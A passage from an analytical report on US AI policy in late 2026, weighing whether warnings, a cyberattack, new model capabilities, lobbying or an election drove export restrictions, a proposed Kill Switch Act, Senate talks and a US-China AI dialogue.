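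Two days later, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced the AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but the status of the channel was still unclear in early December.

### What caused the rise in attention

Warnings, incidents, new capabilities, lobbying and an election all came within six months, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

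The June restrictions came before the attack, the employees' statement and the September resignations. New hacking abilities explain the restrictions best, since officials had been arguing about those abilities for months and the export order followed within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies' own warnings about cyber risks may have helped, because Anthropic had limited access to its earlier Mythos model over those risks. The government's technical assessments of the two new models would show whether officials relied on their own tests or on Anthropic's description. Lobbying might explain why the review period shrank from 90 days to 30, but so might a wish to avoid delays, and comments on the May draft could show which it was.

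The attack's role in the **Kill Switch Act** is less clear. Lieu and Moran had a text before the public knew of the attack, so the attack can't have inspired the bill. It may have determined when they introduced it, and it certainly gave them a better example. Their correspondence with the House's legislative drafters would show when they began and whether they had already planned to introduce the bill that week. If they had, then in Birkland's terms the attack only drew attention to an existing proposal, much as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did.

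The Senate talks in September are the most plausible case of insider warnings influencing lawmakers. The Reuters report connected the alarm in Washington to Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. But on 10 September Gold described a bill close to introduction, and three senators from two parties are unlikely to have written one in two days. Amodei's essay came after that. By then the senators had also had seven weeks to think about Hugging Face, and OpenAI had just classified GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was also lobbying, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Dated drafts of the bill would show what changed after each event, and lobbyists' mandatory quarterly reports would show which companies worked on it.

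Insider warnings probably did more to make the subject urgent than to produce any particular measure. Their effect may also be too slow to see in the weeks after a warning. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for whistleblower protection, and California gave some of them a version of it 15 months later, after most reporters had moved on to other stories.

Unlike the earlier causes, the election determined who can turn attention into law. Those causes were all present in September, when the Republican leaders of Congress could have acted but did not. If Congress passes a strong law in early 2027 without another serious incident, the change of majority will be the most likely reason. If there were a second attack in January, it would be almost impossible to tell whether the attack or the new majority led to the law.
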